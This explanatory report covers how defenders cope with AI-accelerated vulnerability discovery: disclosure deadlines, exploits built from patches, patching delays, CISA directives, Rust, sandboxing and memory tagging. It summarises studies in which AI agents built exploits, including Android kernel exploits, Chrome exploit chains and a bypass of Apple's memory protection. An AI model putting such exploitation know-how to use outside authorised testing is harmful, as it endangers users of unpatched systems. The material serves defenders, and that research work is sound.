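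A person who reports a flaw privately usually sets a date on which they will publish it, whether or not a fix exists. Ninety days has been a common limit. The deadline gives the software's maker a reason to act, and if there is still no fix, publication lets users protect themselves in other ways.

Under its policy through 2026, Anthropic aims to publish a finding after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner, and to hold back full technical details for 45 days after the patch. It can give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days, or change the deadline in unusual cases. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that Anthropic still had not revealed after 90 days.

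For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the limits considerably.

| | Until the end of 2026 | From 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait after a patch before full details | 45 days | 30 days |

If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It also promises to try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings.

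Faster rediscovery makes secrecy less useful, which is a reason to give maintainers less time even though they are overloaded. In RAND's data, the chance that someone else would find and publish a flaw within 90 days was 0.87%. Under the earlier hypothetical of twentyfold search, where a flaw stays secret for about four months on average, the chance is 51% within 90 days and 21% within 30. Some of the people who find it may be attackers, and a long embargo leaves users unaware of the danger.

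Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. He hopes that more people will help check the reports and fixes. He acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but considers that tolerable because none of them is terrible.

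Shorter deadlines help only if the fixes arrive in time. From May to November, maintainers fixed about one of Anthropic's findings for every seven it reported. If that ratio continues and Anthropic keeps strictly to its new deadlines, it will publish many flaws before a patch exists, and attackers won't have to find those flaws themselves.

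## From a fix to patched machines

A released patch protects a machine only after someone installs it, and until then attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. By 2026, studying patches this way was much cheaper than a few years earlier, while the latest breach figures showed owners taking longer to install them.

### What a patch gives away

A patch usually changes only a small part of a program, so comparing the old and new versions shows an attacker roughly where the flaw is. This is easy for open-source software because maintainers publish each change to the code, often with a description. If a company ships only binary code, the attacker can use a tool that matches the functions in the two versions and lists the ones that differ.

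Anyone who notices the new length check in Packhorse's patch can guess that the old version mishandles overlong names. They still have to turn the crash into a working exploit, but they don't have to search for the flaw as the criminal group and the researcher each did.

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues automated part of this work long before language models could help. Their method looked for input checks that a patch had added, calculated which inputs would fail them, and ran those inputs on the old version. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs within minutes. However, it worked only when the patch added an input check, and the researchers counted any input that triggered the flaw as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program.

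Brumley and colleagues also worried that, because Windows Update delivered patches gradually, someone who received a patch early could attack machines still waiting for it. They suggested sending every machine an encrypted patch and releasing the key once most machines had a copy. That would remove the head start from slow delivery, but it wouldn't help owners who choose to wait before installing the patch.

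Language models extended this work to many more kinds of flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Richard Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws. It exploited 13 of them at about $8.80 each. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one.

Costs fell further in 2025. Saad Ullah and colleagues built CVE-Genie, a group of agents that reads a CVE entry, sets up a copy of the vulnerable program and writes an exploit for it. It succeeded on 428 of 841 recent flaws, at an average of $2.77 per flaw. Security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported that their system took 10 to 15 minutes and about a dollar per exploit.

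Exploits for difficult targets still cost more. In April 2026 Anthropic described two exploits that Mythos Preview had built from known flaws in the Linux kernel, each in less than a day and for less than $2,000. The cheaper results came mostly from open-source programs with helpful public descriptions. An exploit that works once on a test machine may also fail on machines with other settings. But even $2,000 is far less than the cost of several weeks of a specialist's time.

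In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) writes that Google's threat researchers have seen attackers build exploits with language models and sellers advertise AI tools for this on underground forums. Some espionage groups linked to China had already become quick at building exploits and sharing them with one another.

Software makers can shorten the period in which a patch is public but hard to get. Before its October release, curl announced that a serious flaw existed but kept the details secret for another week. Stenberg said the project would tell paying customers and the people who package curl for Linux about the flaw and its fix in advance, so they could have their own updates ready on the day the details came out.

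### Why measures of time to exploit disagree

Published figures for time to exploit differ widely. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports VulnCheck's median as 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the mean at minus seven days in its 2026 report.

| | VulnCheck | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from | Publication of the CVE | Release of the patch |
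| Counts to | Earliest evidence of exploitation | First known exploitation |
| Type of average | Median | Mean |
| Result | 80 days | −7 days |

Attacks before the patch count as negative, so a few flaws that attackers secretly used long before the patch can pull Mandiant's mean below zero, even if attackers took months to exploit most of the others. Suppose attackers first use five flaws at −500, 20, 80, 140 and 225 days after the patch. The median is 80 days and the mean is −7, so the same five flaws would give both results.

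The two companies also look at different flaws. VulnCheck includes every flaw it listed in the period as having evidence of exploitation. In the first half of 2026, a third of these were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. Mandiant investigates break-ins, often at large organisations, so it sees more of the attackers who can afford zero-days.

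Neither figure measures how long a typical flaw takes to become dangerous, because both cover only flaws known to have been exploited, and the great majority are not. Both also count only the time until the first known attack on anyone, and a particular target, such as a dental clinic, may not be attacked until long after that.

The fall in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days suggests that attackers have become faster, but the increase in new flaws in 2026 could also explain it. The median covers flaws that became known as exploited in a given period, whatever year they were published. When many more new flaws come out, attackers have more recent ones to choose from, so the flaws they exploit will be younger on average even if attackers work no faster than before.

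A better test is to count the newly published flaws that attackers exploit within a month. Garrity found about 200 such flaws in the first half of 2026, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. So the number of quickly exploited flaws had not yet risen much, even though attackers had far more flaws to choose from and cheaper ways to build exploits. Some evidence of exploitation appears late, so the 2026 figure may still rise.

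For some flaws, even an instant patch would have come too late. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23% of the flaws VulnCheck lists as exploited on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 29% in 2025. deSouza's claim that the gap between disclosure and exploitation has "already largely vanished" is true of that group. But by the same data, owners had at least 80 days to install a fix for half of the exploited flaws, and many owners don't manage it even in that time.

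### How long owners take

Verizon, the telecommunications company, publishes an annual study of data breaches. Tenable, a security company that contributed data to the study, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and that organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

The 43-day median must exclude the flaws that organisations never fixed, so it makes patching look faster than it is. If organisations fix only 26% of flaws, there is no median time to fix for the full set, because more than half have no fix date.

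These numbers mostly describe 2025, before Mythos Preview and the surge in patches that followed. CISA's list already gave organisations nearly 50% more flaws to patch in 2025 than the year before. If a team fixes 39 of 100 flaws one year and 39 of 150 the next, its rate falls from 39% to 26% even though it works just as fast.

Tenable also found that, for nearly every type of product, more than half of the affected machines had not received the fix. Tools for software developers did worst, followed by programs that run virtual machines and programs for managing computers remotely. VulnCheck found that attackers also exploited flaws in developer tools and management software faster than flaws in most other products. These programs are useful to attackers because they often have access to many other machines.

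If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, 2^(−5/30), or about 89%, are still open when an exploit appears five days after the patch. If the exploit appears on day 80 instead, patching has reduced that share to about 16%.

The last column of the table gives the share of machines that, on an average day, are open to at least one exploit for a flaw the maker has already patched. This column also assumes that the maker releases a new patch every 30 days, that each patch fixes a flaw worth attacking, that attackers have an exploit five days after each release, and that every update includes all the earlier fixes.

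| Owners patch half of the remaining machines every | Still open on day 5 | Still open on day 80 | Open to some exploit on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 31% | almost none | 5% |
| 30 days | 89% | 16% | 64% |
| 43 days | 92% | 28% | 73% |

An attacker who only studies patches could therefore get into 64% of the machines on an average day if owners patch at the 30-day rate, but only 5% if they patch half of the remaining machines every three days.

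The calculation also suggests that once attackers can produce an exploit within a week, getting faster adds little risk for owners who patch slowly. At the 30-day rate, an exploit that arrives on day 5 instead of day 80 raises the average machine's time at risk from about 7 days to 39. An exploit on day 1 adds only about four more days. For owners at the three-day rate, moving the exploit from day 5 to day 1 more than doubles the time at risk, but only from 1.4 days to 3.4.

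Averages can also hide how much an attacker gains from the last few unpatched machines. An office with 200 computers that patches at the 30-day rate needs about seven and a half months to get down to one vulnerable computer, and an intruder may need only that one to get inside the network. If owners never patch a fifth of the machines, the vulnerable share stays at 20% or more.

### Products that update themselves, and products that can't

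Cloud services have the shortest patch gap. The company that writes the software also runs it, so it can fix every copy without its customers doing anything. Browsers come close, because they download updates themselves and usually need only a restart. An attacker who learns about flaws from published patches has little time to use them against either.

Automatic updates don't help if the faulty code is inside somebody else's product. This seems to have happened with the SQLite flaw in Android phones, whose owners could install every available update and still be vulnerable.

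Stenberg came across an extreme case at what he describes as a huge US power infrastructure company. Its IT staff had found a copy of curl's code in a Windows system folder, in a file called libcurl.dll. The company's vulnerability scanner had flagged the file for several known flaws, and the staff asked curl's developers to update it.

Stenberg had to refuse. Thousands of Windows programs use curl's code, and many install their own copy of this file. Microsoft's version of curl doesn't use a separate file, so this one had come from some other program. Only whoever built it would know exactly how to replace it, and a copy built differently would most likely crash the program that depended on it. He advised the company to find out which program used the file and ask its maker.

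So curl had fixed the flaws, and the owner knew about them and wanted the fix, but neither could install it. The flaws may have been harmless in that program, since many of curl's flaws affect only unusual settings. But the company couldn't easily check without knowing which program it was.

Developers can build curl's code directly into their own programs, which leaves no separate file for a scanner to find. A computer's owner may then have a vulnerable copy without knowing it. A single computer can hold many copies of curl, each a different version with different flaws.

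Hospitals and factories have a harder problem with equipment that they can't patch at all, or can patch only with the manufacturer's help. A hospital can't restart a patient monitor whenever an update arrives, and a factory may have to stop production to update a controller. When patching isn't feasible, deSouza recommends a separate process with other protections. For instance, an owner might move a device to a network with no internet connection. The flaw remains, but an attacker has to get into that network before exploiting it.

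The worst case is a device whose maker no longer supports it, because any new flaw in it becomes a forever day, a flaw that never gets a patch. Edge devices, such as routers and firewalls at the boundary of a network, are a particular concern because attackers can reach them directly from the internet. Garrity reports that most manufacturers of edge devices had new exploited flaws in the first half of 2026.

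### Deadlines for US agencies

The US government has tried to shorten these delays by setting patching deadlines for its civilian agencies, which CISA issues as binding operational directives. Companies don't have to follow them, but many use them as a guide.

BOD 26-02, from early 2026, requires agencies to identify and remove edge devices that their manufacturers no longer support. Removal is the only complete remedy for a flaw that nobody will fix. The directive allows up to 18 months for most of the work. That is a long time when an exploit costs a few dollars, but agencies have to find, buy and install replacements.

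BOD 26-04, from June 2026, covers flaws that do have a fix. CISA (2026) gives faster exploitation as one reason for it, noting that AI may narrow the time between a patch's release and an attack. Agencies have to consider four things about each flaw:

- whether the affected machine is exposed to the public
- whether the flaw is on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities
- whether attackers can automate its use
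- how much control a successful attack gives them

The answers determine the deadline through a 16-level table. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw when the machine is exposed and attackers are already using the flaw, can automate the attack and would gain full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

The three-day deadline is hard to meet. An organisation that patches half of its remaining unpatched machines every 30 days will have patched only about 7% of them after three days. Doing the usual work slightly faster won't be enough, so agencies need to know in advance which machines are exposed, who looks after them and who can approve an emergency update.

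An agency that meets the three-day deadline may still patch too late, because the deadline applies to flaws that attackers are already using. For these flaws, the directive therefore also requires agencies to check whether someone broke in before the patch was installed, which Tenable (2026) calls "mandatory forensic triage".

The directive also lets agencies put off fixing lower-risk flaws, which is sensible because attackers are known to have used only a small share of published flaws, and each patch carries some risk of breaking something. If an office rushes out 100 patches a month, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an outage, it has about a 39% chance of at least one outage that month. If it rushes only the five most urgent patches and tests the others properly, the chance of an outage from rushing falls to about 2.5%.

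Deferring the rest works only if agencies can predict which flaws attackers will use. CISA's list records exploitation that has already happened, so a flaw can seem unimportant until the first attack. As exploits become easier to develop, attackers may start using flaws that weren't worth the effort before. deSouza warns that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which would make it harder to rank flaws individually.

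It is too early to say how well the directive works, because agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the new deadlines. A 2021 directive also set deadlines for exploited flaws, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, it did not penalise agencies that missed them.

Private companies face similar costs. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to a CNBC report that Hendrix and Faler cite. A county office can't do that. It could turn on automatic updates, but then it has to trust whoever supplies them, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a software library, and everyone who updates right away receives it. deSouza acknowledges this conflict between updating immediately and staying with a version known to be safe.

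### The November 2026 outages

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a *Wall Street Journal* article suggesting that the rush to patch was itself causing failures.

The officials quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) make a weaker claim than the headline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Maintenance includes security patches, but also other work, such as replacing cables. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said each outage had a different cause.

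The FAA attributes its 13 November outage to a router installation, not a security patch. The agency halted flights across the country that day, in the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, forced through the installation of a router on a faulty fibre-optic line after a first attempt had failed in October. He said the resulting flood of messages overwhelmed the network.

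The contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed two incompatible types of router. Either way, the work was part of an upgrade to old equipment. The incident shows that a small change in a remote place can disrupt a national system, which is why people who run old systems are nervous about changing anything.

Microsoft's outage is more closely connected to patching. It began on 12 November and kept many customers out of their email for almost 24 hours. In its *Post Incident Report* (2026), Microsoft blames a hidden defect in the version of Windows that ran its email gateways. Some servers were out of use for planned maintenance, traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting service) had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its servers could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made them stop responding.

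Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that the defect arrived in a July update. The update was made specifically for these gateways, and neither account describes it as a security fix, so it may be unrelated to the then-record batch of security fixes Microsoft released that month. If it fixed an ordinary fault, the outage is evidence that updates are risky, but not that AI bug-finding made them riskier.

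Less is known about the other three. Chase blamed a "software bug" and Apple an "internal update". Either could involve a security patch. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had fully explained the outages. Others in the ABC report found the patching explanation plausible. Of the five outages, one was clearly not caused by a security patch, one came from an update of unknown purpose, and there is too little public evidence to tell whether patches caused the rest.

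The general worry about rushed patches is still reasonable. Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). More patches in less time leave less room for testing, and a bad patch that takes down a hospital's systems may do as much harm as an attack.

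However, Microsoft's case is weak support for delaying patches. The July update had passed load testing and then ran without trouble for about four months. The tests had mostly used weaker hardware with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. An owner who delayed such an update by a few weeks to test it would probably have found nothing wrong, and would meanwhile have stayed exposed to any flaw it fixed.

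The way cloud services update also made the outage larger. When one server failed, its traffic moved to the next, which had the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive, and engineers took about 15 hours to build and install a patch that restored the old code. Running the same software everywhere lets a company fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but a faulty update can also reach all of them.

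## Memory-safe languages and hardening

Each patch removes one flaw and then has to reach every affected machine. Defenders can also act against a whole class of flaws at once, by writing programs in a language that rules out the underlying mistake or by designing software and processors so that attackers gain less from each mistake. These measures work even against flaws nobody has found yet, so an attacker can't get around them just by searching faster than the defenders.

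They have worked best against memory-safety flaws, which attackers value because they can lead to full control of a program.

### How C allows the mistake and Rust prevents it

The mistake in Packhorse could be as short as two lines of C:

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, incoming);
```

The first line sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a file's name. The second copies the incoming name there, character by character, until it reaches the marker at the end, without checking whether the name fits. A 40-character name takes up 41 bytes with its end marker, so the last 25 bytes overwrite whatever the program has stored in the memory just after the reserved space.

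A Rust program checks that every array access is within the array's bounds, unless the compiler can tell in advance that the access is safe. An attempt to write a 17th byte to a 16-byte array stops the program. Someone could still crash Packhorse by sending a name that is too long, but couldn't overwrite other memory.

Another common mistake is to keep using memory after giving it up, which programmers call use-after-free:

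```c
free(name);
log_upload(name);
```

By the time the program writes its log, it may have put something else in that memory, perhaps data from an attacker. A C compiler will build this program, possibly with a warning. In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner no longer needs it. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, but the compiler rejects any code that could use it after that memory is released. The Rust version of these two lines doesn't compile, so the mistake never reaches a user.

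Some code can't follow these rules, for example because it controls hardware directly or calls a library written in C. Rust programmers put such code in blocks marked "unsafe", so reviewers know which blocks need the most attention. Most of Rust's checks still apply there, but the programmer is responsible for the rest, and a mistake can corrupt memory as it would in C. Any flaws in a C library also remain when Rust code calls it.

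### What happened when Android changed languages

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), and their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% (Google, 2024). In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

Memory-safety flaws fell in number as well as in share. Google projected 36 for the whole of 2024, which at 24% implies about 150 flaws of all kinds, down from about 293 in 2019. Other kinds of flaw rose from about 70 to 114, which explains part of the fall in share, but the total still roughly halved.

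Vander Stoep, a Google engineer, also compares the rate of memory-safety flaws in each language's code. Google had found one potential flaw in Android's Rust code, which was about 5 million lines long. That rate is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and people have had much longer to search the older code. AI tools have also improved since Google published the comparison in November 2025. But even if these tools found another 100 such flaws in the Rust code, its rate would be about 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than the older code's.

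The figures also suggest that unsafe blocks are less dangerous than critics feared. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If they had as many memory-safety flaws per line as C, they would contain about 200.

The one flaw Google found was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, and Google fixed it before release. Attackers couldn't have exploited it on most Android phones because Android's usual memory allocator, the code that hands out memory to programs, puts unusable "guard pages" around large blocks. The overflow would have hit a guard page and crashed the program.

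Switching to Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Google's programmers down. They spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and they undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

### Why old code can stay

Google left most of Android's old code in C and C++. This worked because flaws are concentrated in new code, and people find and fix them as the code ages. If a flaw lasts *L* years on average, code that is *t* years old has e^(−t/L) times as many flaws per line as new code. Google's simulation used an average of 2.5 years, which means new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Data from a wider study of open-source programs gives a factor of 3.4.

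Suppose programmers add 60 memory-safety flaws to a program each year and each flaw lasts 2.5 years on average. The number of these flaws levels off at 150. If the programmers then write all new code in Rust and add no more of these flaws, about 100 remain after one year, 20 after five years and three after ten, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

AI search can speed this up. If it cuts a flaw's average life to six months, the program settles at 30 flaws, as in the earlier example. If programmers then stop adding memory-safety flaws, only about four are left a year later, whereas with search alone the count would stay at 30.

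However, old code becomes safer only if somebody keeps finding and fixing its flaws. The formula also treats every flaw as equally easy to find, so the hardest ones, like the 20-year-old flaw in Firefox, will last longer than it predicts. Devices that no longer get updates won't benefit from any of this.

### Why Rust would help curl less

Curl is written in C. In his post *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg writes that 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed in 2026 would probably not have happened in a memory-safe language. A Rust version would still have had the other 67. The share was higher among curl's first 150 vulnerabilities, 61 of which (about 41%) he attributed to C in *Making it harder to do wrong* (2023).

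This doesn't contradict Google's data. Google compared the number of memory-safety flaws per line of code in each language, while Stenberg counted what share of all flaws involved memory safety. If Rust had prevented every memory-safety flaw in both projects, it would have removed 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 but only 17% of curl's in 2026.

Curl's low share is probably due partly to how thoroughly people have tested it. Years of fuzzing remove mostly memory mistakes, so logic mistakes make up more of the remaining flaws. Many of the 2026 reports are also about minor mistakes in how curl's options interact.

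The 17% may also understate how much Rust would hinder attackers, because memory-safety flaws tend to be more serious. OSnews notes that in late 2024, C mistakes accounted for about 40% of all curl vulnerabilities but about half of those rated high or critical. The unusually serious flaw that Anthropic's scanning service found in September 2026 was also a memory-safety mistake.

Logic mistakes can still be serious and last a long time. In December 2024 curl fixed one that had been in its code for 9,039 days, or almost 25 years. In some circumstances, curl could send a user's password for one server to another. Rust would not have prevented the mistake, because sending a password is normal for curl.

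### Translating old programs with AI

If AI could translate C programs into Rust cheaply, defenders wouldn't have to wait for old code to become safer. Tools such as C2Rust already translated C by fixed rules, but mostly into unsafe Rust, which keeps the original program's risky use of memory. In 2024, DARPA started a research programme called TRACTOR to produce translations closer to what a skilled Rust programmer would write.

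AI has made the first draft of a rewrite cheap. The AI rewrite of curl cost $8,600, less than five cents per line of C. At that price, translating 10 million lines would cost about $465,000.

Most programs would be harder to translate than curl, though. Stenberg points out that curl has excellent documentation and thousands of tests, and that AI models have trained on its code for years. The agents could keep correcting their version until it passed the tests. A little-known program such as Packhorse might have few tests, so a translation could pass them all and still mishandle some customers' files. The safety gained also depends on how much of the new code is in unsafe blocks.

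Unless the original project adopts the translation, somebody then has to maintain it and keep up with fixes to the original. Stenberg has no plans to adopt a Rust version of curl and prefers to keep improving the existing code.

Projects can get much of the benefit of a memory-safe language by replacing only their most exposed parts. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, now uses Rust to read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts. These parts handle files from any website a user visits, so an attacker can easily reach a flaw in them.

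### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification goes further than a safe language. Programmers write a precise specification of what the program should do, then produce a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A computer checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested.

The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core part of an operating system, which controls everything else). Its proof, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues described in 2009, covered 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, a program of curl's size would take more than 400 person-years, which is why people have mostly verified small and critical pieces of software.

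AI could reduce the work of writing proofs because a proof checker rejects wrong ones automatically. A model can make many attempts and keep one that passes, just as RoboDuck keeps an input that crashes the program. In *AutoVerus* (2024), Chenyuan Yang and colleagues used language models to write proofs for 150 small Rust tasks and succeeded on more than 90%. These tasks were far simpler than a browser or an operating system, but the models were also much weaker than those of 2026.

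People still have to decide what to prove. If Packhorse's specification omits the rule that customers may open only their own files, a perfect proof won't reveal the mistake. The proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and other software. For example, the 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler worked correctly.

### Sandboxes

Hardening leaves flaws in place but limits what an attacker can do with them. Browsers, for example, run each website's code in a sandbox, a separate process with few permissions. A flaw in the code that displays a page may let an attacker take over this process, but the process can't open the user's files directly. It has to send requests to a more privileged process, so the attacker usually needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox.

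Mozilla saw this succeed when it used AI to search Firefox for bugs. Researchers had previously found several ways out of the sandbox that involved prototypes, which are shared templates that JavaScript objects get their behaviour from. By changing a prototype in Firefox's privileged process, an attacker could change how many objects there behaved. Mozilla changed the design so that prototypes are frozen by default, instead of fixing these escapes one at a time. Its engineers later found in their AI system's logs that the models had tried this kind of escape many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped them.

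The same search did find other ways out of the sandbox, including a gap in the checks on data from a library that Firefox isolates from the rest of its code. Several of the dozen reports that Mozilla published in detail describe escapes, but each starts from a sandboxed process that the attacker has already taken over with a separate flaw.

Android gives a clearer idea of how many flaws a sandbox makes useless to attackers. It runs on a version of the Linux kernel but restricts which parts of the kernel an app can use. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had an AI agent try to exploit Linux kernel flaws with published fixes from an ordinary Android app.

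| Stage | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel flaws with CVE numbers, January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
| In code that an Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Might corrupt or leak memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a test version of Android | 152 |
| Triggered by the agent from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a working exploit | 17 |

The agent tried and failed to trigger 114 flaws. Permission limits stopped it in over 60% of these cases, and in roughly another 20%, Android had turned off the feature containing the flaw.

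Even so, an attacker needs only one of the 17 exploits. Each gave an ordinary app full control of the phone's operating system, with Android's usual defences turned on. The researchers used a publicly available OpenAI model, and working exploits took a median of 14 hours. The cost per working exploit, including all the failed attempts, was $1,692. Most failures happened because the agent reached its spending limit of $1,250 per flaw, so an attacker with more money might have produced more exploits. Fixes that reached Google's Pixel phones during the study arrived a median of 181 days after the flaws were fixed in Linux.

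### Memory tagging

Memory tagging makes the processor check for the two mistakes in the C examples. Each block of memory gets a small secret number called a tag, and a program can use the block only through a pointer (a stored memory address) with the same tag. If Packhorse's overlong name runs into the next block, the tags don't match and the processor stops the write. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so an old pointer to that block usually stops working.

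A tag in Arm's design, which Apple and Google use, has only 16 possible values, so an attacker's random guess is right about one time in 16. Each wrong guess normally crashes the program and may alert someone. Attackers do better if they can find out the tags, as researchers have already done on Google's Pixel phones by measuring small differences in how the processor behaves.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a stronger system of the same name (MIE), which the company introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025 after five years of work. MIE combines tagging with allocators that keep different types of data apart, and takes extra steps to keep the tags secret. It is always on and protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes. MIE does not stop some overflows, such as one that stays within a single block and overwrites another field of the same record. Apple says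 these are rare and seldom lead to a complete attack.

Apple's researchers tested MIE by trying to rebuild real attacks from earlier years. Memory-safety flaws are usually interchangeable, so an attacker can replace a patched flaw with a new one and keep the rest of the attack. With MIE on, the researchers couldn't repair any of the old attacks by swapping in new flaws. Apple was testing its own product, but if the result holds more widely, MIE both blocks individual flaws and makes an attacker's stock of spare flaws less useful.

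### AI against hardened targets

The first public exploit to get past MIE appeared in May 2026, eight months after Apple announced the protection. The security company Calif found two flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit on a Mac by 1 May. The exploit let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, but Calif says getting past MIE also took human expertise.

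Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published about two months later, reports that Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6. The defence that took Apple five years to build delayed these attackers by only a few days, but their exploit soon stopped working on Macs that install updates.

Calif invited others to build an exploit from the same two flaws. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt by an AI agent running on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. After five days, the agent could change some of the kernel's memory but had not gained full control. It worked mostly on a virtual Mac, where one necessary step was harder than on a real one, so MIE may not be the only reason it fell short.

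Other tests in 2026 also produced mixed results. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, got full code execution with 21 of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so with two. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), three AI agents working on flaws in real Linux and Windows kernels often crashed the kernel but failed to turn the crash into control over its memory.

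According to the same paper, Mythos Preview built its much-quoted 181 Firefox exploits in a test without the browser's usual defences. The exploits are therefore evidence that AI can exploit Firefox's flaws, but not that it can use them to take over a user's computer.

By October, AI systems were building complete attacks on hardened products. XBOW used a public OpenAI model to combine three Chrome flaws and run its own code on Windows, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). This took six days, and Google has fixed all three flaws. An unreleased Anthropic model, whose targets also included Linux, built five such attacks in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026).

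In November, Calif posted a video of an exploit on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's extra protection for people at high risk of attack. Calif had not released technical details by 8 November, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), so it is unclear what the exploit can do or whether AI helped to build it.

Hardening therefore no longer limits successful attacks to a few large organisations with rare skills. It still forces attackers to find several flaws that work together, which affects how long their exploits last.

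### How long a chain of flaws lasts

An exploit chain is an attack that needs several flaws in a row, so fixing any one of them breaks it. A chain might use one flaw to take over a browser's sandboxed process, another to get out of the sandbox and two more to take over the operating system.

Suppose an attack needs four flaws, each of which lasts four months on average (roughly the figure from the earlier example of twentyfold search). If defenders find and fix the flaws independently and at a constant rate, that rate is 0.25 per month for each flaw. The four rates add up to one fix per month, so the attack works for one month on average before a fix breaks it.

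| | Average life | Still works after one month | Still works after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw | 4 months | 78% | 37% |
| Chain of four flaws | 1 month | 37% | 2% |

The chain lasts longer if defenders tend to fix the flaws together. If one update always removed all four, the chain would last four months on average. It also keeps working on machines that haven't installed the fix.

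An attacker with spare flaws can replace the broken link and keep the chain working longer, but a fixed stock of spares runs out fairly quickly. Two suitable flaws for each of the four steps keep a chain working for 2.3 months on average, and three for each step, or 12 in all, keep it working for 3.4 months.

An attacker who can keep replacing broken links is in a much better position. If a replacement takes a week on average, and the attacker can work on several at once, the chain works about 80% of the time. If it takes three months, the chain works only about 11% of the time. So hardening can greatly reduce an attacker's access without being unbreakable, as long as it makes each replacement slow to find and build. AI increases that access when it speeds up this work.

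Ordinary updates can also break an exploit without fixing the flaw, because exploits depend on small details of the software. This protects users much less than it used to. Shehada and Qian had their agent adapt each of the 17 Android exploits to a newer version of the same kernel branch and to a neighbouring branch. All 34 attempts succeeded, at a median cost of about $12 for the newer version and $33 for the neighbouring branch.

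### Attacks that don't need a memory flaw

Many attacks don't involve corrupting memory. If Packhorse never checks who owns a file, rewriting it in Rust won't stop customers from opening each other's files, and memory tagging won't detect the problem. A sandbox could stop the attacker from reaching the rest of the computer, but it can't block access to the customers' files because Packhorse needs them to do its job.

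Programmers can write entirely memory-safe code and still forget to require a login for the page where administrators manage accounts, which lets anyone who finds the address create an account. The owner of a sound program may also set it up badly, for instance by making a private folder public or leaving the default password unchanged.

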